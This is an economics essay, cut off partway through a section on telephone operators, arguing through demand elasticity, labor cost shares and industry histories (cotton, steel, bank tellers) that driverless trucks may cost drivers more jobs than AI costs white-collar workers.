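# Demand, Automation and Jobs: Why Driverless Trucks May Cost Drivers More Than AI Costs White-Collar Workers

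## The claim about truck drivers and white-collar workers

Automation affects employment in an occupation in two ways. Each worker produces more, so a firm needs fewer hours of work per unit sold. The product also gets cheaper, so people may buy more of it, and if they buy enough more, the occupation grows. Economists use these effects to explain why some trades grew as they mechanized while others shrank, and a number of writers now use them to judge which occupations AI and robotics may shrink or expand. They usually cite truck driving as an occupation that will lose jobs, and programming, law, accounting and medicine as ones that could gain them.

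In its strongest form, the claim is that cheaper delivery would barely increase the amount of freight. Trucks carry what a country's farms, factories and shops turn out, and a household won't buy a second refrigerator because delivery costs a few dollars less. So driverless trucks, which drive themselves on approved routes with nobody on board responsible for driving, let the country move about the same tonnage with fewer drivers. But many people go without software, legal advice or medical care at today's prices. A small firm never commissions a program it could use, a tenant signs a lease without reading it, and a patient puts off an appointment. If AI lets professionals do the work in a fraction of the time, those people become customers, and the profession can keep its staff or add to it.

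That argument contains two ideas that writers often treat as one. The first is demand, or how much more people buy when the price falls. The second is how many different tasks a job contains, and therefore whether it still needs a person after a machine takes over some of them. The driverless truck has no driver, while the lawyer in the example still works as a lawyer, with better tools. If software did everything the lawyer does, people could buy ten times as much legal advice as they do today with no increase in the number of lawyers.

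### Elasticity, latent demand and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a bakery cuts the price of its cakes by 10 percent and sells 20 percent more, the elasticity is two. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity is above one, and the bakery then takes in more money than before. If it sells only 3 percent more, the elasticity is 0.3, so demand is inelastic and the bakery takes in less. The claim that the nation needs a fixed amount of hauling implies that the elasticity of demand for freight is close to zero, which is a much stronger claim than that this demand is inelastic.

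Few writers on AI and trucking state that demand claim outright. The plainest version comes from an anonymous user, vkou, who was replying in a thread under a comment by gwern on the programmers' forum Hacker News, around 2017. The source is weak, but the reasoning is worth considering. vkou argued that halving the price of electricity would not make a household use twice as much, and that halving the cost of transport would not double the amount of freight, because consumers have fixed budgets and transport is a very small part of what they pay for goods. If trucking companies needed only half their drivers and haulage became 30 percent cheaper as a result, freight would have to double to keep every driver in work. vkou thought that out of the question, but granted that trucking, air travel and container shipping had made many new businesses viable when they arrived. The argument is that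 demand is now close to satiation, meaning that buyers have most of what they want and further price cuts add few sales.

The point about small shares follows from freight being a derived demand, meaning that people buy it only because they are buying something else. As a made-up example, suppose trucking makes up 5 percent of the price of a table and driverless trucks cut the trucking bill by 30 percent. The table becomes 1.5 percent cheaper. Even if furniture buyers are quite responsive to price, with an elasticity of two, they buy only 3 percent more tables, so the elasticity of demand for haulage is about 0.1. This calculation assumes that goods travel as they did before. Shippers could also move freight from rail to road or buy from suppliers farther away, and either would increase trucking even if table sales stayed the same. Demand for white-collar work can also be derived, since few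 people want a tax return for its own sake and a company pays for a contract review because it wants the deal.

Latent demand, the opposite of satiation, consists of purchases that people would like to make but don't at today's price, quality or waiting time. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects most future use of AI to go to work that nobody does now, such as reviewing "the contracts that wouldn't have been reviewed" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, Ezra Klein (2026) writes that an AI system found his symptoms concerning, so he made an appointment with a doctor he would otherwise not have seen. The cause was allergies. Klein also repeats the best-known example of latent demand, from the accounting professor Eldar Maksymov. The first electronic spreadsheet appeared in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants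 days, yet the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years. The economy also grew a great deal over that period, so cheaper calculation can explain only some of the increase.

When latent demand is large enough, using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. James Watt's steam engine got more than twice as much power from the same amount of coal, and by Klein's account demand for coal then tripled. An engine that needs half the coal makes power cheaper, but coal use rises only if customers then want more than twice as much power. Cal Newport's *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* applies the idea to programmers. If one programmer can now do the work of five, software may become cheap enough for many more organizations to commission their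 own. The number of programmers would rise only if organizations bought more than five times as much software.

People who apply the paradox to jobs put labor in the place of coal. Brad DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, takes up a question from the journalist Annie Lowrey, who asks workers whether they are coal or a horse. Customers wanted far more power, but the steam engine burned coal and replaced horses, so it enriched coal owners and ruined horse breeders. Elastic demand does not help the horse, and the second half of the claim builds on this point.

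### Who holds which half

The view that truckers face more risk than office workers owes much to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author. They name two variables, the elasticity of consumer demand and the number of tasks in a job, but their case about trucks depends almost entirely on the second. In their description, a long-haul driver mainly moves a truck safely from one place to another while others load it and handle the logistics, so a company that automates the driving saves the whole wage. A management consultant does seven or eight connected tasks, and a firm that automates the slides still needs the consultant. In this comparison, they bring up demand only for the consultant, as a reason why cheaper and better advice might expand employment. They don't estimate how much more freight shippers would buy, so their ranking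 could hold even if demand for freight turned out to be fairly elastic.

David Oks, whose essay on AI and job loss set off much of this exchange, argues that demand for most of what people produce, from energy to legal and business services, is much more elastic than is commonly recognized (quoted in Arachne's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*). His argument requires that people remain complementary to production, meaning that output is better with them than without them. Eric Daigle's *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job* quotes Oks's explanation that firms would still gain from combining people with an AI that was better at every single task, provided the two together produced more. Oks's claim about demand covers most of what people produce and gives no particular reason to treat freight as an exception.

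Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, makes the narrower white-collar case. Jake Angelo (2026) reports in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* that Slok predicts a "Jevons employment effect", in which cheaper law, accounting and consulting expand those markets and raise the number of firms and workers in them. Angelo cautions that buyers may already have had most of the memos and financial models they wanted, in which case AI would let fewer people do the same work. The spreadsheet example is also less encouraging for lower-level workers, since accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the growth went to a smaller number of better-qualified accountants.

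Clay Wren, replying to Oks, agrees that demand for software is elastic but denies that this generalizes. Wren argues that document review, tax preparation and freelance video editing are bounded markets, where higher productivity leads fairly directly to fewer staff. Arachne calls this dead wrong and points to the law firm A&O Shearman's AI tool for drafting and negotiating contracts, which hundreds of firms now use. That shows demand for AI-assisted legal products, but it is weaker evidence of demand for lawyers, since a firm might buy the tool in order to employ fewer of them.

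Wren has support from an unlikely source, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, who sorts work by whether demand for it has a ceiling. Tunguz calls demand for software infinite, citing the growth in commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting service GitHub from 1 billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week. But commits measure how much code people and machines write, not how much anybody will pay for. He considers demand for bookkeeping, tax filing, insurance claims and contract review finite, because a company files its taxes once a year and signs one contract per deal. Levie, by contrast, sees a large unserved market for contract review. Their disagreement is about facts. If Tunguz and Wren are right, many office jobs have the same demand problem as trucking.

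Others doubt that truck drivers will fare worse than white-collar workers. Uber, which was then developing self-driving trucks, published a model in 2018 in which cheaper highway freight increases shipping so much that local trips need more human drivers, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Will self-driving trucks increase the demand for truck drivers?* (2018). James Pethokoukis (2026), in *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs*, advises distrusting forecasts of both blue-collar and white-collar displacement that ignore real-world constraints and bottlenecks. The 80,000 Hours career guide *How not to lose your job to AI* lists both driving and coding among skills with an uncertain future.

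### Why exposure scores rank the two groups the other way round

Most published rankings of jobs by AI risk put the consultant well above the truck driver. They measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock and the standard reference, counts a task as directly exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. On that definition, according to Imas's summary of the results, about 80 percent of American workers could see a tenth or more of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could see half or more. Workers who spend the day with documents score high, while truck drivers score low because language models do little to help them steer. The score barely reflects the possibility that a different kind of AI might take over the steering.

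Even a perfect exposure score would not predict job losses. When a task takes half as long, the worker may become more productive and better paid, or the employer may have too many workers, depending on demand and on the job's other tasks. For this reason, Imas and the co-author think the consultant's high score could be good news, while a lower score concentrated on the one task that matters could end a driver's job. The economist David Autor made a similar complaint in a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, using the example of taxi drivers. As automation made the work easier to enter, the number of taxi drivers rose by 249 percent between 2000 and 2020, while their wages stagnated. Demand for paid driving has not always been fixed. Passengers bought far more rides once ride-hailing arrived, and each ride still needed a driver.

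### One occupation and the whole economy

A forecast that truck drivers will lose jobs doesn't imply that total employment will fall. Assuming that it does is the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. If driverless trucks make groceries cheaper, households spend the savings on other things, and somebody has to supply those.

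In a 2018 Econlib article on driverless trucks, David Henderson uses farming as the example. The number of American farm workers fell from 11.3 million in 1900 to 2.9 million in 2000, and he attributes nearly all of the decline to technology. Over the same century the labor force grew from 27.6 million to 142.6 million, and total employment kept pace. John Cochrane argues in *Truck Automation* (2018) that as low-cost trucking expands, the businesses that use trucks also expand and hire. David George, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly argues in the firm's article *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that productivity gains sometimes appear as new jobs in an unrelated industry.

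None of this refutes the claim about truckers. Demand for freight can be limited even in an economy with no shortage of work. The fallacy is to infer a shortage of jobs overall from that limit. It is just as common a mistake to conclude that drivers have little to fear because total employment will hold up. Klein notes that competition from China eliminated around 2 million US jobs by the best estimates, in an economy where about 5 million people are hired every month, and still devastated particular towns.

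The answer to the fallacy has limits. It doesn't show how quickly new jobs will appear, and Tawil, mapping the AI jobs debate for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that pessimists worry demand may not expand fast enough to replace the jobs that automation removes. It also assumes that people remain worth hiring for something. 80,000 Hours notes that if AI and robots could do nearly every job better than people, wages would fall in many economic models, perhaps below subsistence. Nor does it guarantee that pay will hold up along the way. Henderson expected more jobs in total within two years of any big shift to driverless trucks, but when a reader asked what would happen to the wages of the drivers they replaced, he answered that they would probably fall.

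## When higher productivity adds jobs and when it removes them

When each worker in an occupation produces more, the occupation keeps its size only if customers buy more. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, uses a simple model of the textile industry to derive how much more they have to buy.

### When wages are the only cost

Suppose that L workers each weave A yards of cloth a day and earn a daily wage w. Together they make A × L yards. If wages are the mills' only cost, a yard costs w/A to make, and competition between mills keeps the price close to that cost:

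p = w/A

At that price customers buy a quantity D(p). The mills weave what customers buy, so D(p) = A × L, and dividing both sides by A gives employment:

L = D(p)/A

Output per worker affects this equation in two places. A larger A means fewer workers for any given amount of cloth. It also lowers the price, which raises D(p). When A rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent and customers buy ε percent more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each yard meanwhile takes about 1 percent less work. Employment therefore changes by

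ε − 1 percent

for each 1 percent rise in output per worker. An elasticity of 0.4 means that a 10 percent rise in productivity costs about 6 percent of the jobs. With an elasticity of 1 nothing changes, and with an elasticity of 2 the industry grows by about 10 percent.

The mechanism is easier to see with a larger change. In a hypothetical town, 100 weavers each earn $100 a day and weave 50 yards, so the town sells 5,000 yards a day at $2 a yard. New looms then double each weaver's output, and the price drops to $1 a yard.

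| Elasticity of demand | Yards sold at $1 | Customers' daily spending | Weavers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 6,600 | about $6,600 | 66 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 20,000 | $20,000 | 200 |

Customers spent $10,000 a day before the new looms arrived. Because wages are the only cost, everything customers spend goes to wages, and the number of weavers equals total daily spending divided by the $100 daily wage. Employment grows if the price cut raises total spending, as it did for the bakery with an elasticity of two, and shrinks if total spending falls.

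The elasticity can change as the price falls. Bessen treats demand as a list of uses that people value differently. A household will pay a lot for its first set of clothes, but it makes curtains only once cloth is cheap. Suppose the possible uses are spread evenly in value from $0 to $10 a yard. At a price of $8, people buy cloth for the top fifth of uses, and a 1 percent price cut increases sales by 4 percent. At $2, they buy it for the top four fifths, and a 1 percent cut increases sales by only 0.25 percent. In this example, rising productivity adds weavers until the price falls to $5 and removes them after that.

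Bessen proves that the same reversal occurs under several common assumptions about how the values are distributed, and finds that it fits the history of cotton, steel and cars. An elasticity estimated from small price changes may therefore be a poor guide for forecasting the effect of a large one, because a service with many unserved customers today can run out of them as its price falls.

### When wages are only part of the cost

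Weaving also takes cotton, looms and a building, and a truck burns diesel whoever drives it. Let s be labor's cost share, the part of the product's total cost that pays the workers in question. If those workers produce 1 percent more, labor cost per unit falls by about 1 percent, but total cost falls by only s times 1 percent. If firms pass on the whole saving, sales rise by s × ε percent, and employment changes by

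(s × ε) − 1 percent

The break-even elasticity, at which higher productivity leaves employment unchanged, is therefore 1/s.

If labor is 40 percent of a service's cost and the elasticity of demand is 1, a 10 percent rise in labor productivity cuts the price by about 4 percent, so customers buy about 4 percent more. But each unit takes roughly 10 percent less labor, so employment falls by about 6 percent. Keeping every job would require an elasticity of 2.5, or 1.25 if labor were 80 percent of the cost. When labor is a smaller share of the cost, higher labor productivity lowers the price less, so extra sales are less likely to save the jobs.

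The share and the elasticity have to refer to the same product. In the earlier table example, the elasticity was two for tables and 0.1 for hauling them. Suppose drivers account for 44 percent of the cost of haulage. Multiplying that share by haulage's elasticity of 0.1 gives 0.044. Drivers also account for 2.2 percent of the price of the table (44 percent of trucking's 5 percent), and multiplying 0.022 by the table's elasticity of two also gives 0.044. Either way, a 1 percent rise in drivers' productivity removes almost 1 percent of their jobs.

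The 1/s rule also assumes that firms use other inputs in fixed proportion to output, which they sometimes don't. In their review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, stress how easily firms can substitute between workers and machines. If programmers get more done in an hour, a company might write a tool itself when it would otherwise have bought a license, and it then needs more programming even if it sells no more of its own product. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how far firms shift toward labor when what labor does becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other inputs. The employment change becomes

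(s × ε) + ((1 − s) × σ) − 1 percent

With a labor share of 40 percent, the break-even elasticity is 2.5 under fixed proportions and 1.75 when σ is 0.5. Trucking is probably close to fixed proportions, since a driver who gets more done still burns as much diesel and wears the tires as much per mile.

### The pay of drivers and software workers

The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's nonprofit research organization, surveys carriers about their costs every year and puts the average cost of operating a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile (ATRI, 2026). Drivers' wages were 81.8 cents of that and their benefits 21 cents, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession*. Wages and benefits therefore make up 44 percent of the cost, so the break-even elasticity is about 2.3. If each driver produced 10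 percent more, haulage would become about 4 percent cheaper, and shippers would have to send 10 percent more freight to keep all the drivers in work.

The 44 percent is an average from a survey that, Lockridge notes, underrepresents truckload carriers, which haul full trailers for single customers. The share also falls when diesel prices rise. Fuel cost about 48 cents a mile in 2025. If that doubled and everything else stayed the same, drivers' share would fall to about 36 percent and the break-even elasticity would rise to 2.7.

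Computer systems design, which includes custom programming, is the white-collar industry compared with trucking here. The figures for 2022, the last year available, come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expenses for Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2024) and its series on the industry's *Gross Annual Payroll* and *Employer's Cost for Fringe Benefits*. The bureau also publishes *Expenses for Truck Transportation* and that industry's payroll and fringe benefits, so the two can be compared on the same basis.

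| 2022 | Computer systems design | Truck transportation |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $504.5 billion | $355.5 billion |
| Payroll | $260.7 billion | $97.6 billion |
| Fringe benefits | $41.3 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Pay and benefits as a share of expenses | 60% | 33% |
| Break-even elasticity | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Both shares cover all employees, including dispatchers in one industry and salespeople in the other. Even so, trucking's share is lower than the 44 percent for drivers alone in ATRI's survey of carriers. Payments to owner-operators, who own their trucks and haul under contract, probably explain part of the difference. These payments count as an expense but not as payroll, although much of the money pays for driving. More than half of the carriers in the survey used owner-operators.

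On these figures, software firms could keep their staff with a much weaker response from customers than trucking companies would need. If demand for both had an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent rise in productivity across all staff would add about 2 percent to employment in computer systems design and remove about 3 percent in trucking. The difference comes entirely from labor's smaller share of costs in trucking.

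But that advantage depends on AI raising the productivity of everyone on the payroll. If it speeds up only the programmers, and they earn half the payroll, the relevant share is 30 percent and the break-even elasticity is 3.3, about the same as in trucking.

### Profits, wages and growth

A firm that automates may not cut its price by the full amount it saves. If trucking companies passed on only half their savings, the break-even elasticity for drivers would rise from 2.3 to about 4.5. The industry's thin margins suggest they couldn't keep the rest for long. ATRI found operating margins below 1 percent among truckload and refrigerated carriers in 2025 and an average loss among flatbed carriers, although fleets with more than 1,000 trucks did better.

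In the short run, though, freight rates depend more on how many trucks are competing for loads than on the cost per mile. Costs rose by 3.4 percent in 2025 while rates stagnated. Rates rose in early 2026 mainly because carriers had cut capacity, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). The first companies to save on drivers might therefore keep most of the savings until enough competitors caught up. During that time, jobs would disappear without much new freight to create others.

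Wages matter too, because the price depends on the wage w as well as productivity A. In the example with a 40 percent labor share and an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent rise in productivity removed about 6 percent of the jobs at an unchanged wage. If workers also won a 5 percent raise, the price would fall by only 2 percent and about 8 percent of the jobs would go. If they accepted a 5 percent cut, the loss would be about 4 percent. Lower pay can therefore protect employment, and the number of jobs may stay stable while the people who hold them become worse off. Drivers' wages rose by 2.5 percent in 2025 while prices rose by 2.7 percent, the second year in a row that wages lagged behind inflation. ATRI attributes the slow wage growth partly to a softer labor market, in which carriers compete less for drivers.

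The number of customers and their incomes also keep growing. To predict employment in his three industries, Bessen adds population, working hours and imports to his demand estimates. If we ignore hours and imports, the yearly change in employment is roughly the loss or gain from the formula, plus population growth, plus income growth multiplied by the income elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in purchases when income rises by 1 percent).

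Suppose productivity rises by 2 percent a year in an industry with a 40 percent labor share and a price elasticity of 0.5. The formula gives a job loss of 1.6 percent a year. If incomes per person rise by 2 percent a year with an income elasticity of 0.5, and population grows by half a percent, demand growth adds back 1.5 percent, and employment barely changes. An occupation with inelastic demand can last for decades this way. If productivity rises by 10 percent a year instead, the job loss is 8 percent a year, and income and population growth still offset only 1.5 percentage points of it.

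Faster technical change therefore threatens jobs where demand is inelastic, but Bessen points out that it creates jobs faster where demand is elastic enough, provided the machines don't replace people completely. In his model, higher incomes also do little to raise demand in a satiated market, because income elasticity is proportional to price elasticity. Both depend on how many uses people don't yet find worth the money.

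Automation can also raise demand without lowering the price, by improving quality or shortening the wait. A shorter wait could matter a good deal to a patient who would pay today's fee but can't get an appointment. Demand also depends on the price of substitutes. Bessen assumes in his model that cloth has no close substitutes, or that their prices change little. Trucks compete with rail, and if automation made trains cheaper too, trucks would take less freight from them.

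### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Many economists describe automation using three effects on the demand for labor that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labor when production becomes cheaper. The new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo also call reinstatement, is the demand for labor from new tasks that people do better than machines. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues name the same three effects in their summary of the theory.

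The first two correspond closely to terms in the employment formula. Displacement is the minus one, the labor each unit no longer needs. The productivity effect within the industry is s × ε, the extra sales from lower costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo also count the jobs that appear elsewhere when customers spend their savings on other things. The formula leaves these out because it covers a single occupation or industry.

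The size of the productivity effect depends on what the machine costs. If a machine does a worker's tasks for almost the same money, the price hardly falls and customers buy hardly any more, but the worker still loses the hours. In the example with a 40 percent labor share, if the new equipment took up half of the savings on wages, the break-even elasticity would rise from 2.5 to 5. An expensive machine can therefore be worse for the occupation than a cheaper one that saves the same number of hours.

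New tasks add back some of the labor that automation removes from each unit of output. Suppose the automation in that example saves 10 percent of the labor, but checking the machine's work takes back 3 percent. The net saving is 7 percent, and employment falls by about 4 percent rather than 6. But checking also costs money, which limits the price cut, so if demand is elastic enough it would hold back job growth. New tasks add the most employment when customers want what they produce, such as a service that nobody could offer before. The new tasks may not go to the people who lost the old ones. For example, someone has to monitor a driverless truck from an office, but that person need not be a former driver.

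### Where the formula stops working

The simple formula applies to small changes. When productivity rises a lot, labor becomes a smaller part of the remaining cost, so each further productivity gain lowers the price by less. The table below gives the demand elasticity that would keep employment constant, assuming that the elasticity stays the same, firms pass on all their savings and the technology costs nothing.

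| Rise in output per worker | Labor is 33% of cost (all trucking staff) | Labor is 44% of cost (truck drivers) | Labor is 60% of cost (computer systems design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Doubles | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Rises tenfold | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

If each driver could move ten times as much freight, the price of haulage would fall by about 40 percent, and the country would have to ship ten times as much at that price for all the drivers to keep their jobs. Even if drivers cost nothing, haulage would be only 44 percent cheaper, because the trucks, fuel and insurance would still cost the same.

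The formula also compares employment before a change with employment after everyone has adjusted. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that models of this kind leave out the unemployment, mismatched skills and slow, costly moves between jobs that displaced workers face. Many workers might have a few bad years even if their industry ends up employing as many people as it did at the start.

Above all, the formula assumes that every unit of output still takes some of the worker's time. Bessen's A makes workers more productive, and he explicitly sets aside automation that replaces them completely. If a load needs no driver, the price elasticity of demand no longer affects drivers' employment. In 2018 Bessen thought that most AI in the following 10 or 20 years would automate only some of the tasks in a job, but he gave drivers and warehouse workers as examples of workers it might replace completely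 in some jobs.

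## Industries where demand kept growing and industries where it leveled off

American textile mills, steelworks and car factories all added workers for decades while machines reduced the labor needed for each unit of output. Later they cut workers, although the machines were improving at much the same pace. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, argues that the machines' effect on jobs reversed because demand approached satiation.

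### How satiation turns job growth into job loss

In Bessen's model, price cuts lead to fewer new uses for cloth once people already buy it for most of the purposes they value. He takes the idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that if stone became cheaper, people would start building with it instead of brick or wood, and would pave roads with it.

In the earlier cloth example, the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from $0 to $10 a yard. Suppose a town would use 10,000 yards a day if cloth were free, a weaver earns $100 a day, and wages are the only cost.

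| Price per yard | Yards per weaver per day | Yards sold per day | Weavers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 11 | 1,000 | 90 |
| $8 | 12.5 | 2,000 | 160 |
| $5 | 20 | 5,000 | 250 |
| $2 | 50 | 8,000 | 160 |
| $1 | 100 | 9,000 | 90 |

When better looms bring the price of cloth down from $9 to $8, output per weaver rises by an eighth and sales double, so the mills hire more weavers. When the price falls from $2 to $1, output per weaver doubles and sales rise by an eighth, so 44 percent of the weavers lose their jobs.

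For any spread of values, the elasticity at a price p is

p × f(p) / (1 − F(p))

where f(p) measures how much cloth people would use for purposes worth about p, and 1 − F(p) is the amount they already buy, for purposes worth more than p. As cloth gets cheaper, p shrinks and the amount people already buy grows, and both changes pull the elasticity down. If the values follow an exponential distribution, the elasticity is exactly proportional to the price, so halving the price halves it. What counts is the price relative to pay, so rising incomes also move buyers along the curve.

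### Cotton, steel and cars

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If American mills had made all that cloth, they would have needed more than three times as much labor at the end of the century as at the start. In a VoxEU column, Bessen writes that the average adult in the early 1800s had one set of clothing, and that families made much of their cloth at home. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, extra cloth went into draperies and upholstery, and textile employment was falling. Production jobs in broadwoven textiles dropped from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and those in primary steel from over 500,000 to 100,000.

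Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand at the start and end of his data for each industry. He calls the figures very rough.

| Industry | Technology that began the fast growth | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | Power loom, 1814 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | Bessemer process, 1856 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | Ford's assembly line, 1913 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

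Wages were only part of the mills' costs, but cotton and steel prices still fell about as much as output per hour rose, presumably because materials and machinery also got cheaper. A break-even elasticity of about one is therefore a fair approximation for these industries, but not for trucking.

Changes in the pace of technical progress can't explain why employment rose and then fell, because output per worker grew at a fairly steady rate in each industry throughout. Economists have also attributed the decline of manufacturing to rising incomes, arguing that people spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities as they get richer. But that doesn't explain why cotton cloth behaved like a luxury in the nineteenth century and a necessity in the twentieth. Bessen adds that prices changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold, while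 output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the inflation-adjusted price of the cloth fell to roughly a thousandth of its starting level.

To test the model, Bessen assumed that the values people place on different uses of a product follow a lognormal distribution, in which many uses are worth a modest amount and a few are worth a great deal. The fitted curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person. The model's employment predictions were also accurate over long periods, except during the Great Depression and, in the car industry, the Second World War.

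The fit of Bessen's model is less impressive than it sounds. The model assumes that the values people place on a good's uses follow a lognormal distribution, which makes elasticity fall whenever the good gets cheaper. His estimates could therefore show how quickly demand flattened, but not whether it did. His plot of consumption per person against output per worker is better evidence because it requires no assumption about how people value those uses. In all three industries, consumption climbs steeply and then levels off.

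Imports also reduced employment. Steel employment fell below the model's predictions after 1982 and textile employment after 1995, which Bessen attributes to globalization. According to earlier research he cites, technology and changing demand account for most of the job losses since the 1950s. Even so, satiation alone would have left more than 16,000 textile workers.

### Spinners, weavers and farm workers

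England had 5,200 spinners working at wheels and 2,700 weavers when Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machinery appeared, according to David Henderson's Econlib article. By 1796 it had 320,000 spinners and weavers, about 40 times as many. Henderson attributes the growth to a high elasticity of demand, since clothing stopped being a luxury.

He gives no source for either count, and the first probably leaves out people who spun part-time at home. Cotton also took customers from wool and linen, and the figures leave out workers in those trades. Cheaper cloth very likely created many jobs, but textile work as a whole probably grew less than the fortyfold rise in paid cotton workers.

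Food is an example of demand that leveled off. The fall in American farm jobs that Henderson describes took farming from 41 percent of the labor force to 2 percent during the twentieth century. He estimates that farm productivity rose about tenfold, while the country's population grew a little less than fourfold. To keep every farm worker busy, each American would have had to consume nearly three times as much farm produce as in 1900, or farmers would have had to sell the difference abroad. People switch to more expensive foods as they get richer, and meat takes more farm output than bread, but appetite limits how much more they consume when food gets cheaper.

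### Bank tellers

Writers on AI most often cite bank tellers to show that automation can preserve jobs. According to the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Chemical Bank opened the first automated teller machine (ATM) in the United States in 1969, and the machine dispensed only cash. Banks installed ATMs much faster from the mid-1990s, and the country had more than 400,000 when Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) appeared. Bessen explains that the machines took over common teller tasks such as paying out cash and accepting deposits, which made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

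The Acton Institute quotes Bessen's estimate that the average urban bank branch needed about 21 tellers before ATMs and about 13 afterwards. Banks therefore needed about 60 percent more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Timothy Taylor, summarizing Bessen's data on his blog, Conversable Economist (2015), writes that the number of tellers held steady and rose slightly as ATMs arrived.

ATMs probably explain only part of the growth in bank teller jobs. A University of Michigan case study puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, while Vanguard's chief economist, writing in Fortune (2026), describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, when ATMs were still rare. The number of bank branches also grew for nearly half a century before peaking at more than 90,000 in 2010,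 according to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. That expansion began before the first ATM, and looser legal limits on where banks could open branches contributed to it.

ATMs had made bank branches cheaper to run, but after 2010 customers began depositing checks and moving money on their phones, which made many branch visits unnecessary. Banks have since closed roughly 20,000 branches. Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010 and job postings by almost two thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, counted 339,200 tellers in 2025. Together, these figures imply fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010, well below the Michigan figure, because counts of tellers differ. The Bureau projects 44,700 fewer tellers by 2035. It still expects about 26,800 openings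 a year, all to replace people who leave, so banks can shrink the occupation largely by not filling vacancies.

Anyone who studied bank tellers in 2005 would have concluded that automation had spared their jobs, but twenty years later the occupation was shrinking. Banks hired more loan officers, personal bankers and fraud specialists as branches shifted from handling transactions to looking after customers, so bank employment held up better than teller employment.

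### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Rotary dials and mechanical switches then let callers connect their own calls. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how this affected the operators and the women who would otherwise have become operators after them.

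AT&T was slow to adopt mechanical switching. Inventors had developed it in the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*), but AT&T didn't recommend it to its regional companies until 1917. At first the equipment cost more than operators and performed worse. It became more competitive as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call every existing one, which made switchboards harder to run. Dials served 32 percent of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, and the last exchange changed over in 1978. The Depression and wartime limits on copper delayed the change.

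Census counts of telephone operators in all industries rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to 205,000 in 1930, even as cities switched to dial, then fell to 194,000 in 1940. After 1930, telephone companies employed fewer operators, but hotels, hospitals and other businesses with their own switchboards employed more. Telephone rates usually went up after a city switched to dial, so cheaper calls don't explain the increase. AT&T kept the savings and cited the new equipment when it asked regulators for higher prices. The network was growing anyway, and its growth was the main reason AT&T automated.

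Telephone operator jobs disappeared more abruptly in individual cities than in the national totals. Most cities with fewer than 100,000 people switched to dial all at once, and the number of young operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent and never recovered. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare women in cities with and without dial service. They used family trees that genealogists had compiled to follow more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, because most women changed their surnames when they married.

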